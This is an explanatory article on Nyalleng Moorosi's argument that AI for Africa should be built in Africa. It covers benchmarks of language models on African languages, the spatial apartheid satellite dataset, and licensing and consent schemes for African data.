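# Nyalleng Moorosi on AI harms and data practices in African contexts

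## Who is Nyalleng Moorosi, and what is on the public record?

Nyalleng Moorosi is a computer scientist from Lesotho who works on data, AI and their effects in Africa. She is a senior researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, and a founding member of the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of machine learning researchers from across Africa. Moorosi (2024) wrote *Better data sets won't solve the problem*, a one-page column in *Nature*. The second half of its title is her main claim: "we need AI for Africa to be developed in Africa".

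Four terms recur in the debate over that claim. Training data are the text, images or recordings from which an AI model learns. According to Techpoint Africa's *How Google is driving artificial intelligence for Africa by Africans*, researchers at Makerere University in Uganda built a program that detects disease in cassava, a staple crop, when the user points a phone camera at the leaves. The training data for such a program are photographs of leaves. It also needs annotation, the labelling of data by people. Someone who knows cassava has to mark each photograph as healthy or diseased so that the model can learn the difference.

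A language model is an AI system that learns from text to predict and produce language. How well it can continue a sentence in Swahili, for example, depends heavily on how much Swahili its developers collected. Low-resource languages have little digital text, speech or labelled data, however many people speak them. Sesotho, the main language of Lesotho, is low-resource despite having millions of speakers. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen et al., 2025) evaluated 20 models and found support for only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2025).

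### From a national laboratory to DAIR

Moorosi lectured in computer science at Fort Hare University in South Africa and worked as a software engineer at Thomson Reuters before she took up AI research, according to the show notes for *DL Indaba*, a September 2018 episode of Google's cloud computing podcast, GCP Podcast. She began her research career at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), South Africa's national science laboratory, where she worked with park rangers to prevent rhino poaching and looked for biomarkers, measurable signs of disease, in protein data from African cancers. CERN's *Moorosi, Nyalleng*, a biography from her later years at Google, also mentions an analysis of election sentiment with the South African Broadcasting Corporation and a project with local academics on the legacy of spatial apartheid, the separation of South African neighbourhoods by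 race and wealth that apartheid law created and that persists today. She has since co-authored a dataset on that subject.

Most of these projects addressed a South African problem and had a South African partner, so Moorosi had direct experience of building AI in the country where it would be used, well before she argued for the practice in print. That isn't enough to conclude that her 2024 column came out of this work.

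In 2018 she joined Google to work at its new laboratory in Accra, Ghana. Mensah (2019), in *Google takes on 'Africa's challenges' with first AI centre in Ghana*, reported that the laboratory officially opened in April 2019 and described it as the first of its kind in Africa. The Senegalese researcher Moustapha Cisse led the team of about ten people, and Moorosi was among the first employees, according to DAIR's *Nyalleng Moorosi*. In 2020 the conference AMLD (Applied Machine Learning Days) listed her projects there, which covered inclusion and fairness in AI and the use of satellite images to understand African cities. At Google, she was first in Google Brain, a research group, and then in the Ethical AI team, according to DS-I Africa, a consortium for health data science.

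Moorosi explained the move to Accra on the 2018 podcast by saying she could "continue to do machine learning and continue living in Africa". African researchers could not count on doing both. Yasini Musa Ayami, a Zambian software engineer and a guest on the same episode, complained that when companies such as Google recruit Africans, the recruits leave for Europe, and African employers then bring in European experts to solve local problems. The Accra laboratory offered recruits a way to stay in Africa, though a US company still owned it. Whether AI built there counts as "developed in Africa" depends on whether the phrase refers only to where the researchers work or also to who decides what they build.

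She was still at Google in August 2021. By November 2024 she was a research fellow at DAIR. DS-I Africa describes her work there as mainly about how to build "with and within community", and DAIR says her research interest is models that "center populations often regarded as peripheral". She belongs to the A+ Alliance, an international coalition against gender bias in AI, and sits on the board of the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group concerned with communication in crises.

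### The Deep Learning Indaba

The Indaba, named after the isiZulu word for an important community meeting, began as a response to the absence of African institutions from the main machine learning conferences. One of these, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, accepted no papers from researchers at African institutions in 2016, according to *Deep Learning Indaba 2018* (2018), an account by Microsoft, one of the Indaba's sponsors. Vukosi Marivate, a co-founder who had also worked at the CSIR, told the GCP Podcast that he and his colleagues kept going to large conferences and seeing few participants from Africa. He thought the work existed but that people at Google or Microsoft in Europe or the United States might not see it.

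The founders planned for about 50 people at the first meeting, held at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg in 2017, but about 700 applied. Marivate put attendance at about 330, from 22 African countries, while Microsoft put it at almost 300. The second meeting, at Stellenbosch in September 2018, drew around 550. By then volunteers had also started local versions, called IndabaX, which together reached more than 1,000 people in spring 2018. These events had very little money. Ayami, who organised the one in Zambia, had to pay for the venue and computers and could take only about 60 participants.

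The Deep Learning Indaba met in Kigali, Rwanda, in August 2025, with 988 people attending in person and more than 200 online. It reports 390 travel grants for that year, and IndabaX events in 47 countries with 6,000 attendees. The 2026 meeting took place in Lagos, Nigeria, in the first week of August. Marivate (2026), in *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people*, gives no attendance figure for Lagos but reports local IndabaX communities in 47 of Africa's 55 countries. The Indaba plans to return to South Africa in 2027 for its tenth anniversary.

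Attendance is a weak measure of research capacity, and the organisers have said something close to this. In the 2025 report, they say the Indaba's deepest value lies in careers, confidence and institutions, and concede that they had not until then gathered systematic evidence of such effects. A more direct sign of capacity is the Indaba's first full set of peer-reviewed proceedings, published in 2025, with 19 papers, many of them on African languages. Another is Masakhane, now a well-known community for research on those languages, which started as an Indaba workshop.

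The Indaba's founding documents also expressed a view similar to that of the later *Nature* column. In their report on the 2017 meeting, which Microsoft quotes, the organisers wrote that "Africans must be owners, shapers and contributors" of advances in AI, having so far mostly received them. Moorosi was one of the organisers, so the passage is evidence of the views of the people she worked with as she formed her own, but it is a collective statement and does not show what she would have written alone.

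### What Moorosi has said and written

Much of the public record on Moorosi consists of short biographies on the websites of employers, conferences and boards. These share whole phrases and cover her jobs in far more detail than her views. Her own writing includes the *Nature* column and a 2017 paper, and she has co-authored research such as the spatial apartheid dataset. Her spoken statements include two podcasts, a few sentences to journalists and some remarks in Kigali in 2025. Most of the direct quotations are only a sentence or two long, so it is hard to reconstruct a position from them.

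The 2018 podcast, subtitled "AI Investments in Africa", is the longest of the recordings. Moorosi was a guest co-host, but the views on investment came from Andrea Bohmert, a partner at the South African venture capital firm Knife Capital. Bohmert said that few African investors had yet put money into AI companies. A $20 million fund was considered huge in South Africa, and a start-up there might raise $2 million or $3 million where a Californian competitor raised $10 million to $15 million. African companies therefore had to turn a profit quickly and could not do years of research first. Bohmert also estimated that every second business plan she received mentioned AI or machine learning, often with little substance.

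As an interviewer, Moorosi asked how many women worked in venture capital and whether the African market was ready for AI start-ups. Bohmert could think of three or four female investment partners in South Africa. On the market, Bohmert replied that the ingredients were there but unconnected, and that large local companies were reluctant to buy from small ones. The interview describes 2018, well before the current boom in AI spending, so the sums are not a guide to the present market.

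Moorosi spoke for herself at the start and end of the episode. She described the Indaba as a community for sharing knowledge and skill, and almost a "yearly pilgrimage". She closed by saying that "AI in Africa is happening", that its results were already visible, and that there was no real need for doubt. Her main inspiration was the Maathai Award, an Indaba prize for African innovation. Ayami had just won it for an app to record the transactions of village savings groups in Zambia.

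That example supports her point less strongly than her words suggest. Ayami himself described the app as still a prototype. Many of the intended users could not read well enough to use it, so his team was considering a switch to a text-based service that works on basic phones, and they hoped to add machine learning once they had data. The case does illustrate the value of being close to the users, since the team learned early that its first design did not suit them.

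Around the opening of the Accra laboratory in April 2019, Moorosi spoke to journalists about bias. She told Techpoint Africa that an algorithm is a function of its data, and that the more diverse the data, the more accurately the algorithm represents the people it is for. Taylor (2019), in *A look at Google's first Artificial Intelligence lab for Africa in Ghana*, also quotes her as saying that developers build for the world they know and forget that others may deploy the result in "foreign neighbourhoods". She said the best remedy was "to have diverse teams working on these algorithms". She therefore already held in 2019 that it matters who builds a system as well as what data it uses, and the 2024 column is less of a reversal than its title suggests. Its call for development in Africa is a stronger demand, though, because a company can assemble a diverse team anywhere.

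Two years later, Moorosi expressed sharper doubts about data when Rayner (2021), in *Forging the future of AI*, interviewed participants in a forum at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, about the state of the field. She said that "ground truth", the recorded answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model, is "actually a system that is full of errors". Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loan decisions. If the bank wrongly turned down creditworthy people, the model learns to turn them down too, and more records of the same kind will not correct it.

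She also appeared that year with the philosopher S. Matthew Liao on CERN's podcast, in *#5 Ethical AI*, an episode on ethics and corporate responsibility. She said that privacy violations, false accusations of crime, wrong diagnoses and false news all existed before AI, and that what AI has done is "amplify all this, and make it bigger". Liao warned in the episode about "ethics washing", meaning principles that sound good but have no force.

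Moorosi made all of these statements between 2018 and 2021, while she worked at Google, the first on a Google programme. The *Nature* column and the Kigali remarks came after she left. If her later position is more critical of large technology companies, she may have changed her mind or become freer to say what she already thought. The earlier quotations are too short to tell which.

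## Why would better datasets not be enough?

Moorosi's doubts about data predate her *Nature* column. *A Critical and Systemic Consideration of Data for Sustainable Development in Africa* (Moorosi, Thinyane and Marivate, 2017) examines the "data revolution for development", the idea that far more data would transform poor societies. Promoters of the idea called data an undeniable opportunity, but critics doubted this because the least developed countries face structural problems that data do not remove. The paper concludes that Africa can make real use of data only if "other ecosystem factors" receive attention at the same time. Its keywords include internet participation and open data, which are plausible examples of such factors.

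Suppose a health ministry uses mobile phone records to decide where to build clinics. Households without phones do not appear in the records, and collecting more records from phone owners will not add them. Even with complete records, the ministry would need analysts to interpret them and money to build the clinics.

Moorosi co-wrote the paper, so she was willing to put her name to its position but did not necessarily originate it. The paper predates her move to Google in 2018, which makes it less likely that she came to doubt data only after leaving the company.

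Moorosi published her column, *Better data sets won't solve the problem*, on 12 December 2024. The 2017 paper left open which factors matter most, but the column's title names one, where people develop the AI.

In remarks in Kigali in 2025, Moorosi said she wanted African industries to adopt products built in Africa, and national AI strategies to reflect labour protections, mineral rights and safeguards against exploitation. Local developers need customers as well as skills, and Bohmert had told her in 2018 that large South African companies were reluctant to buy from small ones. Minerals belong in an AI strategy because the hardware contains metals that African countries mine.

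Governments have more to do before such strategies have much effect. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 African countries on how far they had moved from plans to action. More than half had published or drafted a national AI strategy, but only a fraction had added budgets, laws or a system for monitoring progress. A strategy that mentions labour protections would still need a law and someone to enforce it.

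### Three ways an imported system can fail

A system built elsewhere can fail in an African language because its developers had too little data or did not know the setting, or because its design suits other languages. Better datasets directly address only the lack of data. An example from Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, shows how these causes overlap in practice.

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a large evaluation of language models on African languages, tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could label a Yoruba tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. The tweet called Igbo people, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups, brainless. Gemini labelled it "abuse", but the correct label was "hate" because the insult was aimed at a whole people.

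Missing data could explain the mistake. Yoruba has far less text online than English, and a model trained on few Yoruba insults may recognise the offensive word without identifying its target. The researchers did find that the model had focused on that word. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a similar weakness in school mathematics, scoring 88.8 out of 100 in English but averaging 57.3 in 14 African languages. It could evidently do many of the sums but had trouble with the languages.

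The design of the model could also contribute. Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, usually words or common parts of words. Developers derive these pieces from the training text, so if most of that text is English, the tokenizer tends to break Yoruba words into many small fragments, which are harder to learn from. Yoruba also marks tone with accents, which people often leave out online, as the writer of this tweet did. Without accents, *igbo* can mean the Igbo people or a forest.

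In *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2026) list tokenization among the main obstacles for these languages. They note that a team building for a single language can ask native speakers to help write rules for splitting its words. But even a model made for African languages can have an unsuitable tokenizer. When Ojo and colleagues tried one such model, AfriTeVa V2, its tokenizer failed on Fon, a language of Benin, and they had to use a more general model instead.

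The remaining explanation is that developers don't know the setting. A developer who knows Nigerian politics would probably think to test whether a model can distinguish a personal insult from an attack on an ethnic group, but someone who has never worked in Nigeria might not. Moorosi made a similar point to journalists in 2019, saying that developers build for the world they know.

The way Ojo and colleagues corrected the mistake suggests that Gemini lacked local guidance. They added five labelled examples to the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and Gemini then chose "hate" without being trained on any more Yoruba. Someone who understood the language and the country had to label the examples, but that person did not have to build the model or live in Africa. Local knowledge doesn't guarantee correct labels, though, since the researchers note that native speakers often confuse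 the two categories.

The five examples were data, so the contrast in the column's title is less clear-cut than it sounds. A small dataset made by people with the right local knowledge can add that knowledge to a foreign model. But it only helps if somebody has noticed the problem and the model's owner or user chooses to act on it. The stakes are higher when a platform uses such a model for content moderation.

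### How well do language models cover African languages?

The survey by Hussen and colleagues covered six large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, eight smaller general ones and six made for African languages. The published version counts 41 supported African languages, one fewer than the 2025 preprint. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy had consistent support. The models handled three of the 23 writing systems in active use: Latin, Arabic and Ge'ez (the script of Amharic).

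These figures come from documentation and published papers, so they measure what developers say their models cover. Hussen and colleagues acknowledge that the companies behind most of the large models do not publish a clear list of languages, so GPT-4 may handle some that the survey did not count. The figures may also overstate coverage, because a model can perform poorly in a language it officially supports. *AfriVox* (2026), a study of speech recognition and translation, found substantial differences in performance among African languages that the models nominally support.

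AfroBench directly measures how well language models perform in 64 African languages, using 22 datasets and 15 tasks that range from finding names in a news article to answering exam questions. Ojo and colleagues also made a smaller, cheaper version, with seven tasks and 14 African languages, including Sesotho, to compare each model's performance in those languages and in English. GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model that anyone can download, averaged 80.6 and 43.5. An African developer who chooses a free model over a commercial service therefore loses a little performance in English but much more in the languages most users speak.

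Languages with more text on the web had higher scores. Among the African languages, Swahili, with about 2.4 gigabytes, scored highest, and Wolof, with about 5 megabytes, scored lowest. This counts against reading the column's title as a claim that data matter little. The correlation doesn't establish that text alone makes the difference, since languages with more text also tend to have more researchers and more commercial value. But it would be surprising if several hundred times as much text had no effect.

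AfroBench also compares large models with much smaller ones that researchers had fine-tuned, that is, trained further on labelled examples of a particular task. On the tasks where such training data existed, the small models averaged 70.4, against 58.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 58.1 for GPT-4o. Most of the lead came from a few tasks. The small models scored 84.6 at finding names, against 41.8 for Gemini, but Gemini was slightly ahead at sorting texts by topic. The comparison leaves out mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension, where large models tend to have the advantage, because there was no fine-tuned model to compare.

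About 60% of the benchmark's languages appear in fewer than five datasets, so an average over 64 languages hides how little evidence there is for most of them. The companies also disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to tell whether a model was trained on the test questions.

Newer models have overtaken the ones both studies describe. UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia in Canada, runs a leaderboard based on Sahara, a collection of African-language tests that *Where Are We?* (2025) introduced. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scores 36.0. GPT-5, released that August, scores 50.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, leads with 55.7. Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored only 18.2 in one of the four groups of tasks.

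Developers have released several generations of models since then, so today's best scores are probably higher. Research on African languages lags behind these releases. In October 2026, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) was still reporting results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. Every model it covers did better on average in English than in African languages, although Gemini 2.0 came close to its English result when sorting texts by topic in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic. Cost is one likely reason for the delay. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 on each of the two commercial models they tested and $1,200 on access to open ones.

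Progress has also been uneven between languages. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, which covers older Claude models, compares scores on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. The best results were 91% of the English score in Swahili and 80% in Yoruba, while every model but the weakest reached at least 94% in Bengali. The weakest model reached 53% in Yoruba. Users with little money are most likely to get cheaper models, so the best scores may overstate the quality of the service that many Africans receive.

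### Can local developers keep up?

These gains support a serious objection to developing AI locally, which is that Africans would do better to supply good datasets to the large companies and use the models that result. If a new model from Google or OpenAI can add 14 points or more within months, an African team that spends two years on its own may end up with a worse model than one already on the market. The team also has far less money. Hussen and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million and that of Aya 23, a much smaller multilingual model, at $5 million, and they consider such sums unaffordable for African researchers.

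Small models offer a partial answer. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model built at the University of Cape Town for all eleven official written languages of South Africa. MzansiLM has 125 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while large models have tens of billions or more. Training took about 27 hours on four Nvidia chips at the university, which would cost a few hundred dollars at commercial rental prices of a few dollars per chip per hour. South Africa's National Research Foundation and the telecoms company Telkom helped fund the work.

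The researchers fine-tuned MzansiLM on individual tasks and compared it with much larger models. Llama comes from Meta and Aya-101 from the Canadian company Cohere. AfroXLMR is a model adapted to African languages. The table gives results for isiXhosa, and higher scores are better.

| Task in isiXhosa | MzansiLM (125 million parameters) | Llama 3 or 3.1 (70 billion) | Aya-101 (13 billion) | AfroXLMR-large (550 million) |
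|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning data into sentences | 20.7 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Finding names | 48.4 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 89.9 |
| Sorting news by topic | 78.5 | 68.4 | 94.6 | 97.3 |
| Reading comprehension (guessing gives 25) | 29.4 | 41.3 | 65.9 | – |

MzansiLM beat a model about 100 times its size at turning data into sentences, and one 560 times its size at finding names. But the comparison with Llama was uneven, because MzansiLM had trained on thousands of labelled isiXhosa examples, while Llama was given only a prompt. The result therefore shows the value of labelled data in the language at least as much as the value of a local model. In reading comprehension, where MzansiLM had no labelled examples in isiXhosa, it did little better than guessing.

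Design mattered more than size in some of these tests. AfriBERTa has almost the same number of parameters as MzansiLM but scored 85.0 at finding names in isiXhosa. It is an encoder, a type of model that processes a whole sentence at once to classify its parts, while MzansiLM predicts one piece of text after another. A developer with little money can do very well with an encoder for sorting messages or finding names, but couldn't use it as a general assistant.

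Data remained the harder constraint for MzansiLM. Afrikaans and English make up about 84% of its training text, while isiNdebele, which has about a million native speakers, makes up 0.02%. A team in Cape Town can choose to include isiNdebele, but it can train only on text that people have written and put online. When Lombard and colleagues limited Afrikaans and English to a quarter each, the model got worse at the tasks they tested, so they went back to the original mixture.

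Other small models have a mixed record. Lombard and colleagues cite earlier work in which InkubaLM, a model that the South African company Lelapa AI built for five African languages, matched Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Their own figures for isiXhosa suggest this is a modest achievement. InkubaLM scored 34.3 on the reasoning test and the similar Llama 3.1 scored 34.0, but guessing would give about 33. Lelapa AI also collaborated on AfroBench. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?*, a post on the company's blog, Shikwambane (2026) argues that the AfroBench results support building AI that needs fewer resources. Lelapa AI sells such products, and AfroBench supports this conclusion for only some tasks.

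Adapting a foreign model is often a better use of a small budget than building one from scratch. *AfriVox* reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for three Nigerian languages cut its word errors by up to 54% and beat the previous best results. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) takes a similar approach to text, further training models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on African languages. But adaptation can also make a model worse. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of AI tutors that teach African languages to English speakers, the AfriqueLLM models performed worse than the unadapted originals, probably because their extra training text included a lot of code and mathematics, and because the task needed good explanations in English.

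The objection therefore holds for general-purpose assistants, where no African team has the money to compete and the large models are still improving. It is much weaker for a narrow task in a known language, at least where labelled examples exist. Some of the evidence for small models has little bearing on whether location matters. Researchers at a Canadian university built AfriBERTa, and AfroXLMR is an adaptation of a model from Meta. Both came from work specifically on African languages.

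### What performance scores leave out

A benchmark measures how often a model gets the right answer, not who can change the model, profit from it or withdraw it. Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, a summary of a 2025 session at the Internet Governance Forum, records a warning from the leadership of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. The leadership said that more than 1,000 African start-ups were relying on foreign AI models, which left them exposed if the terms changed. If a model's owner doubles its prices or drops a language, a start-up has to accept the change or rebuild its product, however well the model scored.

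Suppose a foreign model and a South African one perform equally well in Sesotho. If the government of Lesotho wanted a version for court interpreters, it could commission the South African team and agree with them on what the system must do. A large US company might take the work too, but a language with a few million speakers is a small market, and Lesotho would have little influence over the company's priorities. This is a reason to develop models locally even if they worked as well in African languages as in English.

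Location is only a rough guide to control, however. Google owns the laboratory in Accra, but a Kenyan developer who downloads an open model from the United States or China can run it on local computers, adapt it and keep it even if the original company stops developing it. That developer still had no say in what went into the training data, and depends on a foreign company for the next version.

Local ownership alone would not meet the demands Moorosi made in Kigali. An African company can underpay the people who label its data, or use recordings without fair terms for the speakers, just as a foreign one can. Labour protections require laws and someone to enforce them, wherever the developer is based.

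## How should data about Africans be collected, and who should control it?

Moorosi faced the questions of how to collect data and who may use them when co-authoring the spatial apartheid dataset, which maps South Africa's neighbourhoods. Under the Group Areas Act of 1950, the government forced Black, Coloured (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) and Indian people out of urban areas and into townships on the outskirts. South Africa repealed its apartheid laws in 1991, but most townships are still poor.

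The census hides much of this difference. Statistics South Africa, the national statistics agency, puts townships and suburbs in a single class, "formal residential areas". This class includes both the township of Tembisa and the wealthy suburb next to it, according to Internet Health Report's *AI from Above* (2022). The government uses the census to allocate public spending, according to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024). A planner who relies on these classes therefore can't tell whether Tembisa or the suburb is short of clinics.

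### How the researchers found the townships

In *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (2021), Sefala, Gebru and colleagues set out to distinguish townships from suburbs. Raesetje Sefala grew up in a township in Limpopo province. Moorosi hired her at the CSIR in 2018 and later co-advised her at DAIR. Moorosi was at Google when the paper came out and is the fourth of its five authors, so it doesn't reflect her views alone.

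The researchers started with 1,655 places that contained formal residential areas in the 2011 census data. They recruited ten graduate students in Johannesburg who between them had grown up in all nine provinces. Every student reviewed the whole list, marked the places they believed were townships and noted whether they were certain. The students often checked with relatives or township residents.

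A place counted as a township if at least three students marked it, or if one student did and Wikipedia or another outside source confirmed it. No province had more than two students, so any three students included at least one from another province. A small township that few outsiders knew, and that Wikipedia did not list, could easily stay in the data as a suburb. Sefala and colleagues think this is the most likely error, partly because people had to remember what a neighbourhood was like in 2011. Such errors work against the project's aim of making townships visible.

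These labels described areas, not individual buildings. The team therefore took a map of about 12.5 million buildings, made by the electricity company Eskom and the CSIR, and drew a circle roughly the size of a suburban house and yard around each building. They gave each circle the label of its area and laid the labeled circles over 550 satellite images covering the whole country. A 2007 check of the building map found false positive rates of up to 17% in rural areas, compared with about 1% in urban ones.

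The work took two years. Sefala and colleagues give no total cost, but they compare their project with a map of the Chesapeake Bay region in the United States, which cost $1.3 million and covered an area about a seventh the size of South Africa. Their support included a state scholarship, awards from Google, money from DAIR and a graphics card from a poster prize at the 2018 Indaba. The comparison makes their method look slightly cheaper than it was, because South African public bodies had already paid for the images, the census areas and the building map.

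### Why 61% accuracy meant almost nothing

The researchers trained a model on a small part of the data and studied its mistakes to find faults in the labels. The first version used only the census areas, with twelve classes of land. It classified 61% of pixels correctly, but farmland made up 57% of the training pixels, so a model that labeled every pixel as farmland might have done nearly as well.

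Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between the model and the labels, pₒ, with pₑ, the agreement to expect if the model handed out its answers at random in the same proportions:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first model had a kappa of 0.0151. Its observed agreement (pₒ) was 0.61, and the formula gives an expected chance agreement (pₑ) of about 0.604. The model therefore beat chance by less than one percentage point out of a possible 40, so it had learned almost nothing.

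The census areas caused part of the trouble because they record what land is for, and an undeveloped industrial site can look just like a vacant field from above. Adding the buildings removed much of this confusion. The researchers then merged classes that even a person could hardly tell apart in the images, such as farmhouses and smallholdings.

| Labels | Accuracy | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
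|---|---|---|---|
| Census areas, 12 classes | 61% | 60% | 0.0151 |
| Census areas and buildings, 12 classes | 92.94% | 81% | 0.6299 |
| Census areas and buildings, 4 classes | 96.14% | 84% | 0.7578 |

The chance figures can be calculated from the other two columns. They rise because most of South Africa has no buildings, so a model can score highly just by recognising empty land. Even so, the last version achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance. The method also worked in unfamiliar places, with kappa averaging 0.77 when the researchers trained a model on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth.

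The four final classes are wealthy neighbourhoods, non-wealthy neighbourhoods, non-residential areas and land without buildings. They separate townships from suburbs but group townships with villages and informal settlements. Homes on farms count as wealthy, presumably including those of farm workers.

The first findings about change over time are much less certain. In Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg, the model estimated that about 60% of the vacant land developed between 2011 and 2017 became wealthy neighbourhoods and about 30% became non-wealthy ones. The researchers call these results preliminary because they had no labels for 2017 and could not measure the error. The model also estimated that only about 45% of the pixels that were wealthy in 2011 were still wealthy in 2017. This is hard to believe, and the difference in resolution between the two sets of images may partly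 explain it.

### What can consent mean for people seen from a satellite?

The researchers probably could not have asked everyone living in the areas they mapped for consent. Each pixel covers at least a few square metres, so the images show roofs and streets but no recognisable people. The likely harms fall on whole neighbourhoods. Sefala and colleagues worried that insurers might charge marginalised communities more, that lenders might base decisions on the images, and that police or armies might use them for targeting. If an insurer raised its prices across a township, residents who had refused to take part would pay more too.

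The researchers therefore relied on controlling how the dataset was used. In 2021 they offered it only for approved, non-commercial research, through a form that asked what the applicant intended to do with it. In January 2024 MIT Technology Review reported that DAIR planned to make the dataset free and accessible on its website from 2 February. Under DAIR's current terms, anyone can have it free for non-commercial purposes but must still fill in a request form. DAIR decides who gets the dataset, but township residents and others can help correct it by reporting wrong labels on DAIR's online map.

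Despite these limits, DAIR shared the data in January 2024 with South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council, a public policy research body, which was using them to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment. Sefala told MIT Technology Review that it is hard to allocate resources realistically without knowing where the townships are and how fast they are growing. The article appeared the same month, too early to tell whether any budget changed.

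Satellite images become more personal when combined with other records. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, warn that training data for farming tools sometimes include farm boundaries. Publishing a farm's location and size could help someone else take the land. The farmers in that case are identifiable, so a developer can ask them.

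Moorosi worked on the privacy of people in public data well before the spatial apartheid paper. *Project Siphon*, Masilela's account of a project to detect crime from social media, lists a 2015 paper by Moorosi and Marivate, *Privacy in Mining Crime Data from Social Media*. A related 2015 paper by Marivate, *Extracting South African safety and security incident patterns from social media*, describes a prototype that combined posts with locations to measure possible crime. Consent is awkward here too, because someone who posts about a robbery in their street has chosen to tell the public but probably did not expect to supply a crime database.

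*Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) presents a questionnaire that creators of health datasets can use to record how they made them. Its ten authors, including Moorosi, all worked at Google. They interviewed 21 experts and tried the questionnaire on three public datasets. Drawing on earlier legal work, they argue that European and Californian privacy laws focus on notification, consent and the right to deletion, which do not necessarily make collecting or using data ethical.

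The paper gives the example of the most common scale for measuring disability in multiple sclerosis, which was defined for men in US Army hospitals during the Second World War. Even if all those men had consented, the scale might still work poorly for women.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also distinguish transparency from access. A dataset's creators can be open about how they made it and still control who receives it. For example, the documentation for the spatial apartheid dataset is public, but people must request the data.

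### Who controls a recorded voice?

Someone collecting speech can ask each person for consent, so the harder problem is who controls the recording afterwards. Melissa Omino, who directs an intellectual property centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, explains in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* that copyright belongs to whoever makes the recording. That person or organisation then chooses the licence, which sets out what others may do with the data. Omino and others, not Moorosi, proposed the licences discussed here.

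Tarkowski (2026) writes in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* that funders of African datasets typically require CC0, a licence that gives up all rights. Okorie and Omino argue against it with a story based on their conversations with African developers. A group of researchers collects data in 20 African languages, and their funder releases the data under CC0. A large technology company uses the data to build a translation tool and charges more than local schools can afford. The researchers still have their data, but they lack the computers and money to build a rival tool in time. The story illustrates what CC0 allows but doesn't show how often this happens.

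In 2024 Okorie, Omino and other researchers developed an alternative, the Nwulite Obodo (Igbo for "developing a community") Open Data Licence, or NOODL. Users in developing countries, defined as those the World Bank does not class as high-income, must credit the source and share any adaptation on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit chosen by the dataset's provider, such as money, computing or a joint project. Tarkowski notes that this extra requirement does not apply to China, so Alibaba would not have to provide a benefit, while a small university in Portugal would.

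Lelapa AI instead bases its terms on whether a company is African. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence that lets anyone use a dataset for research but makes non-African companies pay. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must fund the production of more data in African languages.

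| | CC0 | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data? | Anyone, for any purpose | Anyone, on terms that depend on their country | Anyone for non-commercial use; companies need a separate licence |
| Who pays? | Nobody | Users in high-income countries, in money or another benefit | Non-African companies |
| Who decides? | The creator or funder, once, on release | The provider, ideally with the speakers | The organisations that made the dataset |

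Neither alternative has been used much. Tarkowski counted only one NOODL dataset in April 2026, but at least two existed by then. Marivate, Dzingirai and Banda (2025) had released a collection of South African terminology under NOODL, and Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) had added about 350 clips from Ugandan radio, so far only in English.

Lelapa AI first applied Esethu to ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight paid speakers. Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand this to 893 hours within a year, but their assumptions do not seem to support the figure. They assume monthly revenue will start at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grow by 20% a quarter, so the year's total would be about 16% of that cost. At the original cost per hour, that would pay for fewer than two more hours.

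### Consent and pay in African Next Voices

African Next Voices, a project with sites in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, has a much larger collection of South African speech, which uses neither NOODL nor Esethu. The Gates Foundation is the project's main funder, and Meta also contributes. In The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025), three of the project's researchers say they collect every recording with "informed consent, fair compensation and clear data-rights terms".

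In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) describe how they collected a speech dataset of the same name in South Africa. It contains about 3,000 hours in seven languages, including some 500 hours of Sesotho. Applicants took a short voice test and had to pass identity and face checks meant to reduce fraud. They then signed a consent contract and recorded about an hour each, mostly at home, in sessions of up to 20 minutes. The team told them to avoid personal content, and stored their identifying details separately in encrypted form. Pay varied by language, but the paper gives no amounts, so readers cannot judge whether it was fair.

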